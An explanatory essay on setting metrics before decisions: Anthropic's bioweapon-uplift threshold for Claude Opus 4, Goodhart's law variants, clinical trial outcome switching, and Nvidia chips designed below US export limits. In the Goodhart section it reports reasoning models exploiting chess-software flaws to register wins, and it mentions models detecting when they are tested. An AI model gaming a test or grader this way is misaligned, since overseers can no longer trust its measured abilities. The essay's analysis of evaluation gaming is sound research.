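# Choosing the metric before the decision: AI thresholds and how they are gamed

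## What it means to fix a metric in advance, and the two kinds of gaming

An AI threshold is a rule that ties a decision about an AI system to a measured number. When the number passes a stated value, for example, a company tightens its security, a regulator steps in, or a forecasting question resolves. Legislators in Europe and the United States have based thresholds on the computation used to train a model, while AI companies' own safety policies rely mostly on tests of what a finished model can do. A threshold could also be based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Rule-makers usually try to choose the metric before anyone has seen the result, so that nobody can pick a convenient one later, but this also tells everyone subject to the rule which number to try to influence.

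Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such threshold in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that describes its tests of the model. The company had to decide whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections that its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In one test, a controlled trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic held that risk would stay acceptable if the plans written with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group's, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio, or "uplift", of 2.53.

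Opus 4 stayed below the threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3 and released the model with the stricter protections as a precaution.

The target quantity is what the decision-maker wants to know. For Anthropic, it was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, which is how *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the purpose of ASL-3. Nobody can run the real experiment, so the trial used a proxy, a measurable number that stands in for the target quantity. The proxy was the graded quality of written plans. Anthropic calls trials of this kind substantially weaker than the real scenario, since a plan on paper leaves out laboratory skill, materials and persistence. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which a stated consequence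 follows. A pre-commitment publicly fixes the proxy, threshold and consequence before anyone knows the result. Printing a threshold beside its result, as the system card does, is weaker because the reader has to trust that the threshold was set first.

The figure of 2.8 is only part of the rule. A full pre-commitment has to fix eight things, and the Opus 4 tests show how much the outcome can depend on each.

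1. The measure. Anthropic ran several tests for ASL-3, and they pointed different ways. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, where anything above 0.80 counted towards ASL-3. It also answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, where the bar was 27.
2. The test data, meaning the exact questions or tasks and who can see them beforehand. One of the tests came from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on laboratory biology, and public questions can find their way into a model's training text.
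3. The effort that testers make to draw out the model's ability. Anthropic generally supplied tools and reworked its prompts after studying failures, but it ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools. A lazier test gives a lower score, and on a test of dangerous abilities the lower score is the convenient one.
4. The scoring rule. On a set of "creative biology" questions Opus 4 averaged 0.45, or 0.81 if one counts only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is a reasonable argument, though the 0.83 on the virology task was a best-of-five score.
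5. The threshold value, including what happens near it. Between 2.8 and 5 the uplift rule gives no verdict at all, and 2.53 turned out to be a grey area too.
6. Who measures, when, and on which version of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, which went through the same trial, did so as an earlier snapshot that was, by Anthropic's account, likely less capable.
7. The consequence. In the usual form of these company policies, as Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, explains it, a developer that has not got the required protections ready halts further development until it has.
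8. The procedure for revision. On a test of virology questions with images, the bar was the average score of human experts, 22.1%. Opus 4 exceeded it. Anthropic called the test saturated, since even an earlier Claude model had done so, and the crossing settled nothing by itself.

Anthropic published enough for outsiders to notice this, and the criticism is not aimed at it in particular. Painter is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and advises companies on these policies. He reports that companies often ask which specific tests can serve as proxies for each of their thresholds. It seems that a company can commit in writing to what it will do when a threshold is reached before it has decided how to measure that threshold.

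### Choosing the metric afterwards

A party that decides or reports can game a threshold by choosing the metric after seeing the results. It runs several tests, reads the results, and then declares which tests counted. It can do this without reporting any false numbers.

Suppose a company has five measures of whether a model is safe to release. The model is unsafe, but each measure independently has a 20% chance of giving the verdict the company wants. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a company that can choose its measure after seeing the results will find a favourable one about 67% of the time. If the company had named one measure in advance, the chance would have been 20%, which is that measure's error rate.

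The 67% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of one model are usually quite correlated. If all five measures always agree, choosing among them gives the company no advantage, and the figure falls back to 20%. Suppose instead that all five share a single outcome half of the time and are independent the other half, so the correlation between any two verdicts is 0.5. The company then gets the verdict it wants 44% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 67%). Using more measures raises the chance, to 89% with ten independent ones. Each alternative scoring rule or model snapshot also counts as another measure, though a highly correlated one.

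A team can choose a favourable measure without being dishonest. If it believes in its model, it will find the favourable test more convincing than the unfavourable one, often for decent reasons, because every test has flaws. Recording the choice of measure with a date therefore helps much more than a promise to be fair.

### Optimising to the metric

Pre-commitment gives no such protection against the party being measured. A developer that knows the measure can change the number without the matching change in the target quantity, which is called optimising to the metric. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) uses the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance during the test. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana around 1970, schools paid outside contractors according to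 pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The contractors defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

A developer can cancel the benefit of naming a measure first by training its model towards that measure. In the example with five measures, naming one cuts the chance of the wanted verdict from 67% to 20% if nobody works on the named one. If training raises that chance from 20% to 70%, everyone is slightly worse off than under free choice. The case for pre-commitment therefore depends on how far a developer can raise the score with little effort, which differs from one proxy to another, and on what the rule-maker publishes. An outside body can announce the measure, the scoring rule and the threshold while keeping the questions secret.

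In AI, the company that sets a threshold is often the one whose model is tested against it. Anthropic trained Opus 4, set the 2.8 threshold, organised the trial and wrote up the result, while Deloitte did the grading. Such a company could in principle game the threshold in either way, and a rule that prevents one kind of gaming doesn't prevent the other.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four ways for a proxy to fail

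The decay of a proxy under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

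*Goodhart's law* (2018) is an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, so it deserves some caution. It describes how central banks in the early 1970s began using the quantity of money to guide their efforts to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. The oil shock and property bust of those years explain some of this, as the post concedes, but not why the chosen aggregates did worst. The post adds that authorities like to show they have met their targets and may go easy on a regulated party whose manipulation helps them claim success, which makes them participants in the gaming.

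Campbell's law, named for the psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related and arguably older. Under this law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. This distortion matters for AI thresholds because a bad threshold can change what developers build as well as misinform the regulator.

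Both laws describe a result but don't explain the mechanism behind it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its set-up, a regulator cannot observe its goal G, so it uses a metric M instead and permits anything for which M is at least c. In the terms used above, G is the target quantity, M is the proxy and c is the threshold.

The regressional variant needs no bad behaviour at all. A proxy equals the target quantity plus some error, so whoever selects on a high proxy selects partly for a high error. If target and error are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve), and the error averages zero, the expected target value for a given score is

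expected target = average + [target variance ÷ (target variance + error variance)] × (score − average)

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. Suppose a class of models averages 50 on a danger scale and one model scores 70. Its expected true value is 60, and half of the 20-point excess is noise. The same holds below the average, which is the side a developer cares about. A company that tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score, 30, should expect its true value to be about 40.

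*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to counter, because anyone who knows the size of the error can shrink the score towards the average. It was probably part of the central banks' trouble. Choosing the aggregate with the best record to date means choosing partly for luck, so some of the breakdown would have happened even if no bank or borrower had reacted to the target.

The formula depends on the bell curve, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, in which the metric equals the goal plus error, but vary the shape of the error's distribution. With normal errors, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with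 a lower value of the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, because that would require knowing the target quantity that the proxy stands in for. They conclude that the point at which a proxy turns harmful "cannot be located ex ante". They write about training models, where an algorithm optimizes one objective very hard, and the formal results cover only particular families of distributions. A test that a developer faces a few times a year creates less pressure. Still, a rule-maker who picks a threshold also does not know at what point the proxy will fail.

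In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, a high score on a virology test might indicate laboratory skill in human experts but not in a model that outscores all of them. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sudden.

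The causal variant arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the target quantity but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a model that optimises for the grader's score then writes longer answers that are no better.

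In the adversarial variant, another agent has goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant place this variant closest to Campbell's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described it as unlikely in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their grader deliberately, but said that later systems might be able to. In 2025, Maier and colleagues cited experiments in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were told to win against a chess engine. Once the models had inferred that they would lose by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the game software to register a win.

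*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the scheme, objects that the regressional variant does not feel like part of the original law, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. The first objection seems historically right, since Goodhart was describing what happens when a measure is used for control. The regressional variant is still worth keeping for someone writing a threshold, because it shows how much disappointment to expect when everyone behaves well. The second objection is stronger. "Adversarial" covers Volkswagen's software, the Texarkana contractors and a model that tampers with a chess program, and the remedies (inspecting the product, hiding the questions, securing the test software) have little in common.

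### The case for a rule and the case for judgement

The main advantage of fixing a metric in advance is that people who disagree about AI can still agree on it. Painter argues that sceptics who think dangerous abilities are decades away have no reason to object to a rule that applies only once those abilities appear, and if they are wrong, a response is ready. Developers also learn which protections they will need and when. Painter says he has seen this change budgets, because managers who had treated security as a side activity realised that it could one day delay their next model. He has an interest in these policies, which METR helped to invent, but the mechanism is plausible, though it works only if managers believe the rule will be enforced.

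Fixing the metric in advance also guards against wishful interpretation. By the time the results arrive, a company has paid for the model and has customers waiting, so some of the people deciding will want to read an ambiguous score as harmless. Anthropic describes a slower version of this danger in its notes on the creative biology test. Comparing each model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small changes hide the crossing of an important line. A threshold set two years earlier doesn't shift with each new model.

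A commitment to a metric needs competent outsiders to check it. Painter worries that companies' reports blur the difference between showing that a model is below a threshold and merely exploring what it did on some tasks. To show that a model is below a threshold, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it fails. The two kinds of report are easy to confuse in a company's public statements, and an unchecked commitment will not prevent that.

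Gasser and colleagues take the opposing view and object to fixed numbers in general. They argue that AI evaluations are part of the industry they are supposed to judge. Developers organise their work around benchmarks and models can detect when they are being tested, so every fixed metric eventually loses its meaning, a problem they call the "measurement trap". In their view, replacing a worn-out benchmark with a harder one only delays the problem until that one wears out too. They propose rules that specify who decides, who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, but set no target number. Regulators would look at several measures side by side without combining them into one score, check regularly whether each still tracks what it should, and put an expiry date on every evaluation framework.

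A model whose parameters stay fixed during a test learns nothing lasting from it, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it, and that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. Adaptation happens in later training, on data that people select. The article's own evidence is of this kind, since OpenAI disclosed that several benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The difference matters because a rule can require developers to keep test data separate from training data, but it could do nothing about adaptation that happened by itself.

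The simpler claim that metrics become less useful over time is much harder to dispute, and Painter, who favours thresholds, agrees with it. METR spent months building research tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In early 2025 he reported that models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours. He expected it to become steadily harder to prove a model incapable by pointing to tasks it fails.

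Using judgement to weigh several measures has its own difficulty. A panel that weighs five measures after seeing the results is free to choose its verdict, unless someone has fixed beforehand how the measures combine. The rule for combining them also strongly affects the rate of false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 20% chance of a false alarm, false alarms occur 67% of the time when any one alarm triggers the consequence, but 0.03% of the time when all five must agree. Gasser and colleagues want several measures to "discipline judgment", but they do not give a rule for getting from the measures to a verdict.

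Their most practical example is a pre-commitment. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices for a plan that states in advance which changes the system will undergo and how the company will validate and assess them. Giving a metric an expiry date works in much the same way. The date will be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can say when a proxy will fail, but it prevents people who have just seen an unwelcome result from deciding that the metric is broken.

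A rule fixed in advance can also set the conditions for breaking it. The early proposals for company safety policies had an escape clause for a developer that thinks the risk from AI in the world is already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. The developer could continue past its own threshold, but it would have to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was real and present. Painter counted the details of this clause among the unsolved problems of 2025, beginning with what a company would have to do to count as calling for intervention.

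## Clinical trial registration: what happened when outcomes had to be named first

Since the early 2000s, medical researchers have had to name their measures before a trial, and other researchers have checked how well they comply. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol. The investigators name the primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, and the rest are secondary outcomes. Outcome switching happens when investigators look at the data and then present a different measure as the main one, or quietly drop a disappointing one. Choosing the metric afterwards in this way can make a useless drug look effective.

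Under the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any single outcome. If a trial has 14 outcomes, a realistic number, and they are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁴, or about 30%. Correlation between a patient's outcomes makes the real chance lower, but still higher than the 2.5% readers assume.

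Registration is meant to stop investigators from choosing a trial's outcomes after seeing the results. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 law and opened in 2000. Investigators enter the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. The registry dates each entry and keeps the old versions, so anyone can see whether an outcome changed. Investigators may still change an outcome, but under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, they have to declare the change and give a reason.

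### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from between 1970 and 2012, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year. Investigators rarely leave trials of that size unpublished, so missing results were less of a problem than usual. They found 55 trials and recalculated each result by the same standard.

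Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no significant effect. None of the earlier investigators had registered their trial before publishing, and all of the later ones had.

Registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that the later trials were a harder test because they compared drugs with effective treatments, since the share using a placebo hardly changed (60%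 before, 64% after). They say that their design cannot show that registration caused the drop.

In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones had received their first funding before 2000, so their investigators can only have registered partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the original design. A change in the kind of outcome measured does not explain the drop. About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate measure such as blood pressure or the thickness of an artery wall, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent deaths, and only 4 of the later ones did. But among trials judged on deaths or clinical events such as heart attacks, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

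Null results can also become more common while the registration rules stay the same. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials from four leading medical journals, all published well after major journals began requiring registration. The primary outcome was null in 3 of 5 trials from 2010–2015 and 9 of 12 from 2021–2025, while the trials grew much larger. These counts are too small to establish a trend. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 mega-trials (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so 8% is not a normal success rate for very large registered-era research.

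The best evidence in Kaplan and Irvin's paper comes from the later trials alone, so differences between the two eras don't affect it. In 12 of the 25, investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to pick their measure at the end, they could have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, which is not far from the earlier rate of 57%. This shows that investigators had an opportunity to pick a favorable measure before registration, but doesn't show that they took it.

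Some of those 12 benefits were probably real. If none of the 25 treatments worked and each trial had 14 independent outcomes, about 7 or 8 trials would show an apparent benefit on at least one outcome by chance. Switching outcomes can therefore mislead even without a false positive, by presenting a real effect on a minor outcome as the main finding.

### Checking the reports against the registry

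In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether investigators report the outcomes they registered. They took all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each report with a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the investigators had declared the change. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

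Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The investigators had specified 915 outcomes in advance, about 14 per trial, and 386 of these appeared nowhere in the published reports. The investigators also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, but the reports of 13 trials omitted at least one primary outcome.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

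| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that its editors use their judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. Both positions have some merit, because a short article has little room for a dozen secondary outcomes. But a reader who sees only the article cannot tell whether an editor or an investigator left an outcome out. CONSORT requires only that researchers disclose such changes, as Goldacre and colleagues did in their paper when they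 added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun.

They recorded discrepancies without judging motives, so their counts don't measure gaming directly. An earlier review of 27 studies, which they summarise, comes closer. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies checked whether the switches favoured significant results, and found that they did in half of the trials.

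Registration seems to do much less when nobody compares the registered outcomes with the reported ones. The heart institute was closely involved in most of its later trials. At the journals, undeclared changes to outcomes got through peer review in most of the trials, even though the registry entries were public and the rules were clear. Registration lets critics check a report, but someone still has to spend one to seven hours doing so, and the journal's editors have to care about the result.

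### Registered reports in psychology

Some psychology journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results. In this format, called a registered report, reviewers assess the research question and the methods. Researchers gain little by switching outcomes, because the journal publishes null results too.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

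The gap is hard to interpret, however, because researchers choose which format to use. Those who doubt a famous finding and expect a null result have good reason to want guaranteed publication, while those confident of a positive result need that guarantee less. Some of the difference may therefore come from the hypotheses rather than the format, and Scheel and colleagues claim only that reduced bias is a plausible factor.

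Even so, 96% is too high to believe. Psychologists usually aim for studies that detect a real effect about 80% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the tests should have failed even if every hypothesis had been true. Replications avoid much of the selection problem because they test the same hypotheses again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites the best-known replication effort, from 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

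### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Registering heart attacks as a trial's primary outcome does not change the patients' disease, but an AI developer that knows which test will be used can train its model to do well on it, or to do badly if the test measures dangerous abilities. The medical evidence is therefore good evidence about choosing a metric after seeing the results, but very little evidence about optimising to a metric.

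The choice of outcome affects which drugs companies develop, and a poor proxy can lead them to develop drugs that don't help patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats increased cardiac deaths and arrests. The drugs could have passed if the investigators had registered the suppression of irregular heartbeats as the primary outcome, even if they had reported it faithfully.

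In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing AI tests for which it would supply common metrics, scoring and test data that developers had not seen (Defense One, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is very different from the dangerous abilities that concern most safety policies.

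AI tests are also cheap to repeat. A heart trial takes years and few funders would pay for it twice, whereas another run of an AI experiment can take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a simulated experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. She varied the model, the instructions, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could run all of these privately, pick one, and then register it as if it were untried. Vaccaro's proposed registration form asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but it relies on the researcher to answer honestly.

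When testing for dangerous abilities, testers have to rework their prompts and tools if the model fails, so a protocol frozen in advance could make a dangerous model look harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, handles this much as CONSORT does. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely in advance what they are measuring. If they then revise the protocol, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Testers can then vary their effort to get a pass without changing the definition of one. The guidance does not cover trials with human participants, such as the one in which Anthropic had people draft weapons plans with Claude.

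### Schemes for preregistering AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposed a general six-phase procedure for registering AI evaluations, arguing that developers have the same incentive to report good results as drug companies do. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a plan, which they file in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They may keep the registration private and show it only to selected reviewers. That is understandable for a test about biological weapons, but it means fewer people can check the report against the plan, as Goldacre and colleagues did for medical trials.

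A few researchers already work this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before generating any of the data it reports. Its software also stopped if a provider returned a different model version from the one the researchers had named.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a neater way to prevent secret trial runs. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, then registered it on 25 March 2026 with a rule for which future models would count. They ran it on six models released after that date, which nobody outside the developers could have tested before registration. The same approach could work for AI thresholds, which usually have to apply to models that do not exist yet, but a public protocol gives developers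 time to train for it.

A smaller project, PRML, deals only with timing. Its software turns a file containing the metric, the threshold and other details into a short code that would change if anyone edited the file, and an independent service timestamps the code. A developer that prints a threshold beside its result in a system card could then show that the threshold came first. It could still register several thresholds and show only the convenient one, unless it had to disclose every entry. On the *PRML* page of the funding site Manifund, the founder describes reading 29 published case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and being able to work out the decision rule in only 3. The founder is raising money to fix this problem, so an independent check of the count would be useful.

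Preregistration remains rare in AI. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of 635 benchmarks with a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for every benchmark. This probably understates how common preregistration is, because the database draws mostly on existing records that may have no place for such a link. Their other figures are more troubling for anyone who hopes to copy the medical model. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% margin about half the time.

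Goldacre and colleagues could compare public registry entries with published articles without anyone's permission, but outsiders usually need permission to check a developer's internal tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), when an outside assessment relies on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether the results are published.

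## US chip export limits: products designed to fall below the number

Export limits on computer chips show how companies optimise to a metric, which clinical trials could not show. A chip maker can read a legal limit and design its next product to fall just below it. The United States has published such limits for AI chips sold to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, responded with the A800, the H800 and the H20. Their specifications are well known, so anyone can see what Nvidia changed and what it kept.

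The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wants to limit China's ability to build advanced AI and supercomputers for military use and surveillance. It uses engineering figures as proxies for how much a chip would add to that ability. A chip whose figures reach the bureau's limits needs an export licence, and in 2022 the bureau announced that it would presume against granting most of these licences.

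### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more and had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score was the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. A chip reached 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau assumed the highest values the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to test the chip.

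Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 (312 × 16), barely above one limit, and links of 600 GB/s, exactly at the other. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100. Nvidia cut the chip's links from 900 to 400 GB/s but left its score at 15,832, more than three times the limit.

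Slower links make training less efficient, because a large model is trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Engineers can recover much of the loss by scheduling the exchanges while the processors are busy. The Chinese company DeepSeek described doing this in December 2024, when it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall below the export threshold, which the rules allowed.

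### Why products gather just below a limit

Economists call this clustering "bunching", and it appears wherever a small change in a number has a large consequence. In an invented example, a chip scores 100 for performance, costs $10,000 to make and sells for $20,000. The price falls by $200 for each point lost. Customers abroad would buy 20,000 of these chips, but the law bans exports of any chip that scores 80 or more.

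The company earns nothing abroad from its full-strength chip. It can sell a version that scores 79 for $15,800 and make a profit of $116 million. A version that scores 70 would earn only $80 million in profit, so the company stops at 79. Going from 80 to 79 costs it $4 million in lower prices but lets it sell abroad. The company would also design just below any other limit above 50, the point at which the price no longer covers the cost. A regulator who sets the limit at 80 should therefore ask whether a market full of chips that score 79 would be acceptable.

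Now suppose the law bans only chips that score 80 or more and have fast links, and slowing the links lowers a chip's price by just $1,000. The company keeps the full performance, slows the links and makes $180 million. When a ban applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a chipmaker can avoid it by failing whichever condition is cheaper to fail, much as Nvidia did in 2022.

### The 2023 revision and the H20

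The bureau revised the limits a year later. According to Export Compliance Daily, it justified the change by pointing to chips that fell below the 2022 limits and were still useful for training. It dropped the bandwidth test, renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure called performance density:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

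performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, as in manufacturers' advertised speeds, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only silicon made with an advanced process counts towards the area.

Performance density is a defence against a particular workaround. As Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains, a buyer could otherwise combine many smaller chips to get the power of one restricted chip. A small chip with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres, to take an invented case, would be far below 4,800, but its density of 6.8 would put it in the most restricted group. The new limits for data-centre chips were:

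| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created a lighter procedure for the less powerful group of chips. An exporter could notify the bureau before the first shipment to China and wait 25 days to hear whether it objected. This let officials use their judgement on chips near the limit.

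The revision brought both the A800 and the H800 under control, and Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It used the same kind of die as the H100, 814 square millimetres in area, with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled. The two chips are on opposite sides of the limits:

- The H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.
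- The H20 performs 148 trillion. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

The H20 was 1.3% below the TPP limit of 2,400 and about 9% below the density limit of 3.2, so it avoided even the notification procedure. The grey zone had moved the bunching from 4,800 to 2,400 but had not removed it. The density measure also suited Nvidia because unused circuits count towards a chip's area and so lower its density.

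| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s links that it had removed from the H800, because the bureau no longer counted them. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and the bureau had never counted memory speed.

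### What the H20 lost and what it kept

The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, which consists mostly of arithmetic. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, along with the electricity, space and networking to run them. The lower number reflected a real loss of capability, so for training the H20 looks more like compliance than gaming.

When a finished model runs for a single user, its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters for each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second (3,350 ÷ 70) and an H20 57 times. The H20 could therefore in principle produce text about 19% faster than the H100, which the United States had banned. The advantage shrinks or reverses when a chip handles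 long documents or many users at once, because arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck again.

This gap mattered more after 2023. Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, need far more computation to run than earlier chatbots. Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, also has models generate large amounts of text. TPP was a decent proxy for a chip's value in 2022, when the concern was mostly about pretraining, but it was a worse one by 2025, even though nobody had tampered with it.

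Whether the limits failed depends on which year's limits are meant and what the chips are used for. The 2022 limits mostly failed, judging by the bureau's own explanation for replacing them. DeepSeek's V3 is further evidence that they failed, but it is weak evidence about the 2023 limits, because DeepSeek trained it on a type of chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until those limits took effect. The 2023 limits made chips designed for China much weaker for training but left them strong for running models.

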